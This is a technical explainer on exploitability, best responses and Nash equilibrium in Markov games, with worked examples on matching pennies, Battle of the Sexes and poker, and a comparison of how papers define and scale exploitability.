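# Exploitability and distance to Nash equilibrium in multi-agent reinforcement learning

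## Markov games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Exploitability measures how much any one agent could gain by changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, while the others keep theirs. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain this way. Researchers use exploitability to evaluate trained policies, mostly in competitive two-player games, because agents' results against each other are a poor guide to how they would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat them.

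Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained such an opponent to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a similar attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by playing against itself and plays far above human level. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a 97% win rate for that adversary against a 2022 KataGo network. Amateurs easily beat these adversaries (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025), which defeat KataGo by steering it towards a ring-shaped group of stones whose safety it evaluates incorrectly.

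The weakness is also hard to remove by training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving. By the end, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already met. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games, even with the defender's search set well above superhuman strength. Changing the network architecture did not remove the weakness either, so they suspect the cause is self-play, since an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where its strategy fails.

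Other games give similar results. In *Legends of Code and Magic*, a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found agents that were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. This result rests on one training run per agent, so the exact gap could easily change. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the policies from several multi-agent training methods for a fighting game and trained an opponent against each. Every opponent eventually won more than half its games, and the paper concludes that none of the methods had reached an equilibrium or come close to one. If the two sides of the game are symmetric, a win rate above one half shows that the policies were not at equilibrium. Whether they were close depends on how far above one half the win rate went and on the definition of "close".

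### The game and its policies

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the standard model, which now goes by the names stochastic game and Markov game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A finite discounted Markov game consists of

- players $1,\dots,n$, and for each player $i$ a finite set of actions $A_i$;
- a finite set of states $S$, with a distribution $\mu$ over the state in which play starts;
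- a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each player, which depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$;
- the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step of a Markov game, the players see the current state and act simultaneously. Each player then receives a reward, and the game moves to the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of single-agent reinforcement learning. A Markov game with a single state and a single step is a one-shot game such as rock-paper-scissors. Games that end also fit the model. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) represents the end of a game as an absorbing state, which play never leaves and in which every player's reward is 0.

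Markov games assume that every player sees the state, which rules out card games with hidden hands. Those games need a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each player acts on its own history of observations. We can still ask how much a player would gain by switching policy, but arguments that treat each state separately need reworking.

A stationary policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$ a probability distribution $\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)$ over actions that depends on the state $s$ but not on the time step. In a product policy, the players randomise independently given the state, so $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. Agents that run separately, each with its own random numbers, play a product policy. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all players except $i$.

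### A two-state example

Here is a small numerical example with two players, row and column. The game starts in state A, where each player chooses "out" or "enter". If both enter, the game moves to state B without reward and stays there. Otherwise, it ends with payoff 0. In state B, they play matching pennies at every step. Each shows heads or tails, and row gets +1 and column −1 if the two match, with the signs reversed if they differ. The discount factor is 0.9.

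Four probabilities describe any stationary product policy in this game. The policy under test sets them as follows.

| Player | Probability of entering at A | Probability of heads at B |
|---|---|---|
| Row | $x=0$ | $p=0.6$ |
| Column | $y=0$ | $q=0.5$ |

So both players stay out at A. At B, which they never reach, row leans towards heads and column tosses a fair coin.

### Value, horizon and occupancy

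The value of a joint policy $\pi$ to player $i$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards:

$$V_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Averaging $V_i^\pi(s)$ over the start distribution $\mu$ gives $V_i^\pi(\mu)$. Rewards lie in $[-1,1]$, so values are at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. This bound is the effective horizon, which is 10 in the example.

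The discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the game continues after each step. If rewards are not discounted but the game stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then step $t$ takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, and the expected total reward is the same as in the discounted game. The game lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry explains that Shapley's original games had this form, with a positive chance of stopping at every step. The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is only a rough cutoff. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 10 steps, but later steps still carry about 35% of the total weight, and it takes 44 steps before the remainder falls below 1%.

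At B, the row player's expected reward per step is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so $V_1(B)=10(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and the column player's value is the negative of this. The tested policy has $2q-1=0$, so both players have value 0 at B. They also have value 0 at A, where they stay out.

Papers scale values differently, which matters when comparing their results. Here values are unnormalised discounted sums, as in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL* (Barakat, 2025). *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) multiplies the sum by $1-\gamma$, which keeps every value in $[-1,1]$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a possible gain of 0.01 on that scale is a gain of 1 on the unnormalised one. The reward range also matters. *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Golowich, 2023) takes rewards from $[0,1]$ in the discounted setting, without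 the factor $1-\gamma$, and stretching that range to $[-1,1]$ doubles every difference between values.

The factor $1-\gamma$ does belong in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that play spends in each state:

$$d^\pi_\mu(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid \mu,\pi).$$

These shares sum to 1. Multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ splits a state's share among the joint actions. If one exchanges the sum over time with the expectation in the definition of value, the result is

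$$V_i^\pi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s}d^\pi_\mu(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r_i(s,a).$$

A policy's value is therefore its average reward under its own occupancy measure, multiplied by the effective horizon. Its behavior in states with zero occupancy does not affect this value.

In the example, if both players always enter, A gets a share of 0.1 (the first step) and B gets 0.9. Row's value from A is then $10\times 0.9\,(2p-1)(2q-1)=9(2p-1)(2q-1)$. With the policy under test, A also gets 0.1, but the end state gets the other 0.9 and B gets nothing, so changing $p$ and $q$ has no effect on either player's value from A.

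### Best responses

A best response for player $i$ to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that earns $i$ the most possible while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. In a Markov game, finding one is a single-agent problem. Once the others' policies are fixed, their actions are just another source of randomness, and one can average over them:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

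This is a Markov decision process with player $i$ alone in it. Its best achievable values solve the Bellman equation

$$V(s)=\max_{a_i}\Big[\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)V(s')\Big].$$

Applying the right-hand side to two value functions gives results whose largest difference over all states is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the original functions. A map that shrinks distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, so the equation has exactly one solution. A policy that chooses a maximising action in every state attains the solution's values from every starting state.

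If the other players' policies are stationary, player $i$ has a best response that is stationary and deterministic. Randomising cannot help, because an average over actions never exceeds the best of them. Memory cannot help either, because the next reward and state depend only on the current state and action. As Daskalakis and colleagues note, a deterministic Markov policy can therefore do as well as any history-dependent one. The argument fails against opponents that remember past play or are still learning, because the current state no longer contains everything relevant to what they will do next.

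This reduction makes the attacks on Go programs feasible. Tseng and colleagues train an adversary against a frozen copy of its victim. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so the victim is part of the environment. Deep reinforcement learning may fail to find the optimum, in which case the true best response is stronger than the adversary.

Best responses need not be unique. In the example, every row policy is a best response to the column player's policy. A leads to the end whatever row does, and at B heads and tails both average 0 for row because column plays each with probability 1/2.

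### Nash equilibrium and the value of a zero-sum game

A product policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if every player's policy is a best response to the others, that is, if

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)\le V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

Nash introduced the equilibrium concept for one-shot games in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. Albrecht and colleagues describe how to check whether a joint policy is an equilibrium by solving $n$ single-agent problems, one to find each player's best response. If any best response earns more than that player's current policy, the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

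Every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, extended the result to any number of players with any rewards. His equilibrium satisfies the Nash condition from every state, which is stronger than satisfying it from the start distribution.

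Fink's proof takes a joint policy, finds each player's best-response values against it, and collects all the joint policies that use only optimal actions given those values. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then supplies a joint policy that belongs to its own collection. Barakat sketches another route, which looks more like a learning rule. Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ be player $i$'s value from taking $a_i$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and let $g_i(s,a_i)=\max(0,\,Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)-V_i^\pi(s))$ be the improvement, if any, that this brings. Now update every player in every state by

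$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\longmapsto\;\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+g_i(s,a_i)}{1+\sum_{b}g_i(s,b)}.$$

The update shifts probability towards actions that beat the current average. It is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, a policy that it leaves unchanged. At that policy, $V_i^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_i^\pi(s,\cdot)$ over the actions player $i$ uses, so at least one of those actions does no better than average and has $g_i=0$. The update divides that action's probability by $1+\sum_b g_i(s,b)$. Since the probability does not change, the sum must be zero, and no action beats the average. This holds in every state, so $V_i^\pi$ solves player $i$'s Bellman equation and $\pi_i$ is a best response.

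None of this gives a fast way to find an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-hard to approximate even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker target that lets the players coordinate their randomness. The result holds for two players who take turns, when the approximation must be within some constant from every state. Researchers expect no polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-hard problems. In large general-sum games, one usually has a policy from training but no equilibrium to compare it with, so it is useful to have a measure that doesn't require one.

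Two-player zero-sum games are better behaved, because each has a definite value:

$$v(\mu)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(\mu)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(\mu).$$

The first expression is the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent, and the second is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. For one-shot games, the two are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem does not carry over directly to Markov games because $V_1$ is not convex-concave in the two policies, so Shapley's argument works state by state. It starts with a guess $V$ at the values of future states, which turns each state $s$ into a one-shot game with payoffs $r_1(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. The minimax values of these games form a new guess. Changing the payoffs of a one-shot game changes its value by at most the largest payoff change, so this step also shrinks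 distances by the factor $\gamma$. Repeating it converges to a unique $v$, and playing optimally in each state's one-shot game with $V=v$ is an equilibrium.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give player 1 this same value. Take two of them, $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$. Player 2 cannot gain by switching from $\pi_2$ to $\sigma_2$ in the first, so $V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}\le V_1^{\pi_1,\sigma_2}$. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from $\sigma_1$ to $\pi_1$ in the second, so $V_1^{\pi_1,\sigma_2}\le V_1^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}$. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the values are equal. In general-sum games, equilibria can have different values. Albrecht and colleagues discuss a coordination game in which one equilibrium gives each player 10 and another gives each player 5.

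In the two-state example the value is 0 from both states. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 at B by playing a fair coin, so entering B from A is also worth 0. There are many equilibria. From A, row's value under any stationary policy is $9xy(2p-1)(2q-1)$. Row can raise this to $9y\,|2q-1|$ by choosing $x$ and $p$, and column can likewise secure $9x\,|2p-1|$. Both must be 0 at an equilibrium, so each player either never enters or plays a fair coin at B.

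The policy under test meets these conditions because both players stay out, so it is an exact Nash equilibrium of the game that starts at A. It would remain one even if row always played heads at B, since neither player can reach B alone. It is not an equilibrium of the game that starts at B, where the only equilibrium has both players tossing fair coins. Against a row player who shows heads 60% of the time, column does better by always showing tails.

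## What exploitability measures

A player's deviation gain is the amount it could add to its value by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies:

$$\delta_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu).$$

For a product policy, player $i$'s gain is never negative, because the maximum runs over all of player $i$'s policies, including the current one. Every gain is 0 exactly when no player can earn more by changing only their own policy, which means that $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that the sum and the maximum of the gains over players therefore reach 0 at the same policies.

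Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1 and a loss −1. If both players always play rock, they tie every round. Either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a deviation gain of 1. If both instead play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, they still average 0 against each other. Paper would win 40% of rounds against this mix and lose 30%, for an average of 0.1, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.1. Each player's deviation gain is therefore 0.1.

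In the running example, suppose play starts at state B, where row shows heads 60% of the time and column tosses a fair coin. Both players have value 0. If column switches to always showing tails, it wins 60% of the steps and loses 40%, for an average payoff of 0.2 per step. With an effective horizon of 10, column's deviation gain is 2. Row's gain is 0, because every policy breaks even against a fair coin.

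The column player can gain by deviating here, but the flaw is in the row player's policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, we can cleanly assign such flaws to the policies responsible.

### The duality gap in two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game $V_2=-V_1$, so player 2's best response is whatever makes $V_1$ smallest. The two gains are

$$\delta_1(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1'}V_1^{\pi_1',\pi_2}-V_1^{\pi},\qquad \delta_2(\pi)=V_1^{\pi}-\min_{\pi_2'}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2'},$$

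with all values taken from the start distribution $\mu$. In the sum, $V_1^\pi$ cancels. What remains is the duality gap, which Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, split by adding and subtracting the game value $v$:

$$\delta_1+\delta_2=\underbrace{\Big[v-\min_{\pi_2'}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2'}\Big]}_{e_1(\pi_1)}+\underbrace{\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}V_1^{\pi_1',\pi_2}-v\Big]}_{e_2(\pi_2)}.$$

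The first bracket depends only on player 1's policy. It is the most player 1 could guarantee, $v$, minus what $\pi_1$ does guarantee, so it cannot be negative. The second bracket is the corresponding shortfall for player 2. These are the one-sided exploitabilities, which is the older meaning of "exploitability". Ganzfried notes that the term traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games.

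The guarantee for a single policy follows at once. Against any opponent $\pi_2'$,

$$V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2'}\;\ge\; v-e_1(\pi_1)\;\ge\; v-(\delta_1+\delta_2).$$

A duality gap of 0.1 means that player 1's average payoff is at most 0.1 below the game value against any opponent. This includes opponents that remember past play or learn during the game, since memory gives no advantage against a fixed stationary policy. The guarantee does not depend on the partner that $\pi_1$ trained with.

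Both gains are needed for this bound. Suppose that at B row shows heads 60% of the time and column 40%. Column already wins 0.4 on average and could win 2 by always showing tails, so its gain is 1.6. Row currently loses 0.4 and could win 2, so its gain is 2.4. The gap is 4, the sum of two one-sided exploitabilities of 2 each. Column's gain of 1.6 alone would understate the 2 that row can lose, because column is already ahead. For the same reason, the largest deviation gain and the larger one-sided exploitability differ (2.4 and 2 here), although both are called exploitability.

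Because the gap splits this way, policies from different equilibria can also be combined to form an equilibrium. If $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ are equilibria, all four one-sided exploitabilities are 0, so $(\pi_1,\sigma_2)$ has a gap of 0 and is an equilibrium too. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses this property to define a "Nash strategy" for one player alone, which makes little sense in other games. More generally, if $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ each have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, then $(\pi_1,\sigma_2)$ has a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$.

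The one-sided measure requires the game value, which may be unknown unless the game is symmetric and the value is 0. The duality gap can be computed without it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as half the duality gap, which is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. At B, with the tested policy, this opponent wins 2 as the column player and 0 as the row player, for an average of 1. When exploitability is 0, an agent that plays both positions cannot lose on average to any opponent, which Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls arguably the most appealing property of equilibrium policies.

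### Head-to-head results and the worst case

The usual alternative to measuring exploitability is to let agents play each other and count wins. Rudolph and colleagues object that the results can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, which makes any ranking by strength unclear. They add that researchers have not agreed on a common set of opponents, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

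A ranking can be badly wrong, as a small calculation shows. Suppose half the opponents in a pool always play scissors, a quarter always play rock and a quarter always play paper.

| Policy | Average score against the pool | One-sided exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.25 | 1 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

Of the three policies, the more exploitable ones rank higher against the pool. If the scissors players switched to paper, always rock would drop to the bottom. The policies' exploitability would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the pool.

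Still, the pool's scores are real, and someone who knew that those were the opponents should play rock. Schmid gives a chess example of the same choice. One move wins a pawn whatever the reply. A second move wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. A player guarding against the worst case would choose the first move. With the usual piece values of 1, 5 and 9, the second move is better on average unless the opponent finds the refutation more than about 29% of the time.

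*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures how much equilibrium play gives up by not exploiting its opponents. It trains an agent to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to solve. Against the most exploitable of twelve test opponents, the agent won 0.839 big blinds (a poker betting unit) per hand, while an equilibrium strategy won 0.018. Across all twelve, the agent's average advantage over the equilibrium strategy was 0.106 big blinds per hand, but almost two thirds of that came from the most exploitable one. Against four of the others, the agent scored lower than the equilibrium strategy, in two cases by more than the noise.

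The agent also did 0.05 per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent. It could lose much more to other opponents, because an equilibrium opponent does not adapt to exploit its mistakes. For example, a row player who always shows heads at B breaks even against a fair coin but loses every step to a column player who notices the pattern and exploits it.

Exploitability also cannot distinguish between exact equilibria, though they may perform differently against weak opponents. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compared equilibrium strategies from two solvers against opponents that fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the results differed by 0.018. The paper describes this difference as modest, but it is about a third the size of the game's value, 1/18.

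Whether the worst case matters seems to depend mostly on who can study the policy. A policy that plays a few games against strangers may never face its best response. But if opponents can practise against a frozen copy, as the attackers of KataGo did, they can train towards that best response. Rudolph and colleagues argue that low exploitability tends to bring reliable wins in complex games, so the two aims conflict less there than in rock-paper-scissors.

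### What changes with general-sum games and more players

All the guarantees above assume $V_2=-V_1$. Without this assumption, the deviation gains still detect Nash equilibria, but they are a much weaker guide to how a policy will perform with new partners or opponents.

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. One version has these payoffs, with row's first:

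| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players going to the opera is an equilibrium, as is both going to football. If the row player follows the first equilibrium and the column player follows the second, both get 0, and either could gain 1 by switching. Replacing the zeros with −1000 leaves both equilibria intact but makes the mismatch worse. Schmid notes that players who choose different equilibria can end up arbitrarily badly off. So in a general-sum game, a gap of 0 shows that the joint policy is an equilibrium, but this guarantee does not carry over when one player's policy is paired with a new partner.

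Some general-sum games don't have this problem. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a class of games between a defender and an attacker, strategies from different equilibria always combine into an equilibrium, even though the defender's payoff can vary between equilibria. With three players, the problem can arise even when payoffs sum to zero. For example, one can add a third player to Battle of the Sexes who makes no choices and pays the other two their winnings. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the original two players still face the same coordination problem.

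In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy by self-play, without human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, a single agent based on human data did very poorly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed among six agents based on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria. The results are evidence of incompatible conventions, but they cannot establish whether either group was near an equilibrium.

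A deviation gain also doesn't measure harm to other players. In the mismatched pair above, column gains 1 by switching to the opera, and row gets 2 as a result, so row benefits from being "exploited". Now suppose column gets 1 whatever it does, but one of its actions gives row 1 and the other gives row −100. If column currently takes the first action, nobody can gain by deviating and the policy is an equilibrium, yet column could reduce row's payoff by 101 without reducing its own. A measure of harm would compare row's current value with its value under the worst policies the others could adopt. In a two-player zero-sum game, this difference equals column's deviation gain, which is probably why the name exploitability stuck.

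With three or more players, a coalition can also gain by deviating together, which exploitability does not measure. In one zero-sum example, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to collude, and player 3 has no choice to make. If neither colludes, everyone gets 0. If only one tries to collude, that player loses 1 and the other two get 0.5 each. If both collude, they get 1 each and player 3 loses 2. When nobody colludes, every deviation gain is 0, because each gain is computed for one player changing policy alone, yet player 3 would lose 2 if the other two colluded. Exploitability could instead be defined over groups of players, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of players, and a policy that resists all of them may not exist.

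### Large populations, and what exploitability says about welfare

A version of exploitability for very large populations makes it easy to see how little the measure says about how well the players do. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, survey games with infinitely many identical players, in which each player's reward depends on its own behavior and on the distribution of everyone else's. If the whole population uses policy $\pi$ and thereby produces the distribution $m^\pi$, the mean-field exploitability is

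$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';m^\pi)-J(\pi;m^\pi),$$

where $J(\pi';m)$ is the total reward of one player who uses $\pi'$ while the population's distribution is $m$. There is a single gain, since the players are interchangeable, and the distribution stays fixed when one player deviates, since one player in an infinite population has no weight. The measure is 0 exactly at a mean-field Nash equilibrium.

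One of the survey's examples is a mean-field prisoner's dilemma. If a share $c$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets $3c-(1-c)=4c-1$ and a defector gets $4c$, so defecting is always better by 1. The average reward is $c(4c-1)+(1-c)4c=3c$, so the exploitability is $4c-3c=c$. As the population goes from full cooperation to full defection, exploitability falls steadily from 1 to 0 and the average reward falls from 3 to 0. An algorithm that minimised exploitability would therefore lead everyone to defect, which gives the lowest average reward.

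Equilibria can also be good. In the coordination game, the equilibria with payoffs of 10 and 5 both have deviation gains of 0. Economists compare equilibria with the best achievable outcome using the price of anarchy, which is the best average reward divided by the average reward in the worst equilibrium. This ratio has to be reported separately because it can't be calculated from deviation gains.

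Mean-field exploitability is also only an approximation for a finite group. Laurière and colleagues explain that, under suitable assumptions, a mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the game with $N$ players, with an error that vanishes as $N$ grows. In the dilemma, if all $N$ players defect and one switches to cooperating, that player makes up a share $1/N$ of the population, so its reward goes from 0 to $4/N-1$. The gain is 1 with two players and 1/3 with three. Universal defection, which is an equilibrium according to the mean-field calculation, is therefore an equilibrium of the finite game only when there are at least four players.

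### The same formula for correlated policies

So far, we have assumed that the players randomise independently. Many learning methods produce a joint policy in which the players' actions are correlated, for instance because it averages over many rounds of training in which both players were changing. The formula for $\delta_i$ can still be applied to such a policy, with $\pi_{-i}$ as the other players' part of it, but the result has a different meaning.

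Suppose the couple in Battle of the Sexes toss a coin that both can see, and it decides whether they go to the opera or to football together. Each gets 1.5 on average. A player who ignores the coin and always goes to their favorite event meets the other half the time and gets 1 on average, so the deviation gain is −0.5. The proof that gains are never negative fails here because the players' current behavior depends on the shared coin, and a player who deviates stops using it.

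A joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating to a policy it must commit to before learning what the joint policy would have it do. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because no player can gain by deviating even after seeing its own recommended action. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors both players always make the same choice, drawn at random with probability 1/3 each. They always tie, and a player who committed in advance to any fixed choice would also average 0 against the other's uniform play, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other is also playing rock and would win by switching to paper.

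In two-player zero-sum games, letting each player randomise independently using its own part of the joint policy can recover a Nash equilibrium. For a stationary joint policy, each best-response value depends only on the other player's part, and the current value cancels in the sum as before. The sum of the two correlated gains therefore equals the duality gap of the separated policies. In the rock-paper-scissors example, both players then play uniformly, which is the equilibrium.

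In other games this step fails. If the couple replace their shared coin with one coin each, they miss each other half the time and each get 0.75 on average. Either of them could get 1 by always going to their own favourite event. Separating the policies therefore raises the gain from this deviation from −0.5 to 0.25.

Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker-like games, adjusts the policy at each decision point and averages the policies over iterations. *Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that in general-sum games the method guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ganzfried ran it on a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards and measured the exploitability of the average policies. By this measure, they did very well for several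 hundred iterations and then became significantly worse.

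## Combining deviation gains over players and states

So far, each deviation gain has been a single number per player, with play starting from the distribution $\mu$. We can also compute the gain from each state separately:

$$\delta_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

This gives a table with a row for each player and a column for each state. The table below is for the policy under test in the two-state example.

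| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player's gain | 0 | 0 |
| Column player's gain | 0 | 2 |

The end state would add only zeros. The policy's exploitability can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on how we combine these four entries. Papers often use the same name for different ways of combining deviation gains, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula.

Each entry is the total a player could gain from that state onwards, including gains from flaws in later states. Suppose the row player entered at A with probability 0.1. The column player could then enter too and always show tails at B. This would be worth $0.1\times0.9\times2=0.18$, so the flaw at B would also produce a positive gain from A.

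### Maximum, sum or mean over players

Fix a state or a start distribution, and let $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ be the players' gains from there. The three usual ways to combine them are

$$\text{Nash gap}=\max_i\delta_i,\qquad \text{NashConv}=\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad \text{mean gain}=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i.$$

A product policy has no negative gains, so

$$\text{mean gain}\;\le\;\text{Nash gap}\;\le\;\text{NashConv}\;\le\;n\times\text{Nash gap}.$$

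NashConv equals the Nash gap when only one player can gain, and it is $n$ times as large when all $n$ players can gain equally. At B, the tested policy has a Nash gap of 2, a NashConv of 2 and a mean gain of 1. If the column player shows heads 40% of the time, the gains of 2.4 and 1.6 found earlier give a Nash gap of 2.4, a NashConv of 4 and a mean gain of 2.

The choice matters more as the number of players grows. For example, in a game with 100 players, one policy might let a single player gain 1 and the others nothing, while another lets every player gain 0.01. NashConv is 1 and the mean gain is 0.01 for both policies, but the Nash gap is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

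All three measures appear in the literature as "exploitability" or under a similar name. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, use the word for the sum. They note that in a two-player game an ε-Nash equilibrium has exploitability of at most $2\varepsilon$, and that exploitability of $\varepsilon$ guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use the word for the mean. Their best search program for Leduc poker has an exploitability of 0.9074, which would be 1.8148 under the survey's definition. The Nash gap lies between these two numbers, but the mean alone does not determine where.

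Caen and colleagues use "exploitability" to mean the one-sided measure from the previous section, which is defined for a single strategy. Their software reports NashConv for a strategy playing against itself, so they divide by 2 to get exploitability. This is exact if the two seats are interchangeable. In Leduc poker, one player acts first, so half of NashConv is the average of the strategy's exploitabilities in the two seats.

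The name "Nash gap" also doesn't reliably indicate how the players' gains are combined. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, define it as the sum of the two players' gains. They prove that their learning algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring this sum down to $\varepsilon$. An algorithm with the same rate for the larger of the two gains would have to bring that gain down to $\varepsilon/2$ to guarantee a sum of at most $\varepsilon$, which would take about $2^8=256$ times as many samples.

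With $n$ players, the choice between the maximum and the sum of their deviation gains can change how a result scales. In *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Barakat and He (2024) use the maximum, or Nash gap. They study games in which a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. They prove that the number of training iterations needed to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, while earlier bounds grew at least linearly in $n$. But guaranteeing a NashConv (the sum) of $\varepsilon$ from this result would require a Nash gap of $\varepsilon/n$, and the bound would then grow as $n^{2.5}$.

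Their guarantee also averages over training, bounding the "Nash regret", which is the average Nash gap of all the policies produced. If this average is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of those policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

If a paper reports an exploitability of 0.05 in a five-player game, the Nash gap (the largest gain of any player) is between 0.01 and 0.05 if that number is a sum of the players' gains, and between 0.05 and 0.25 if it is a mean. A reader who doesn't know the formula can therefore place the Nash gap only within a factor of 25, before considering how the paper scales its values.

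### The start distribution or the worst state

A player's gain from the start distribution is a weighted average of its row in the table:

$$\delta_i(\mu)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,\delta_i(s).$$

This holds because a single best response is optimal from every state at once.

Daskalakis and colleagues define two kinds of approximate equilibrium, which differ in how they treat the states. For a stationary product policy $\pi$,

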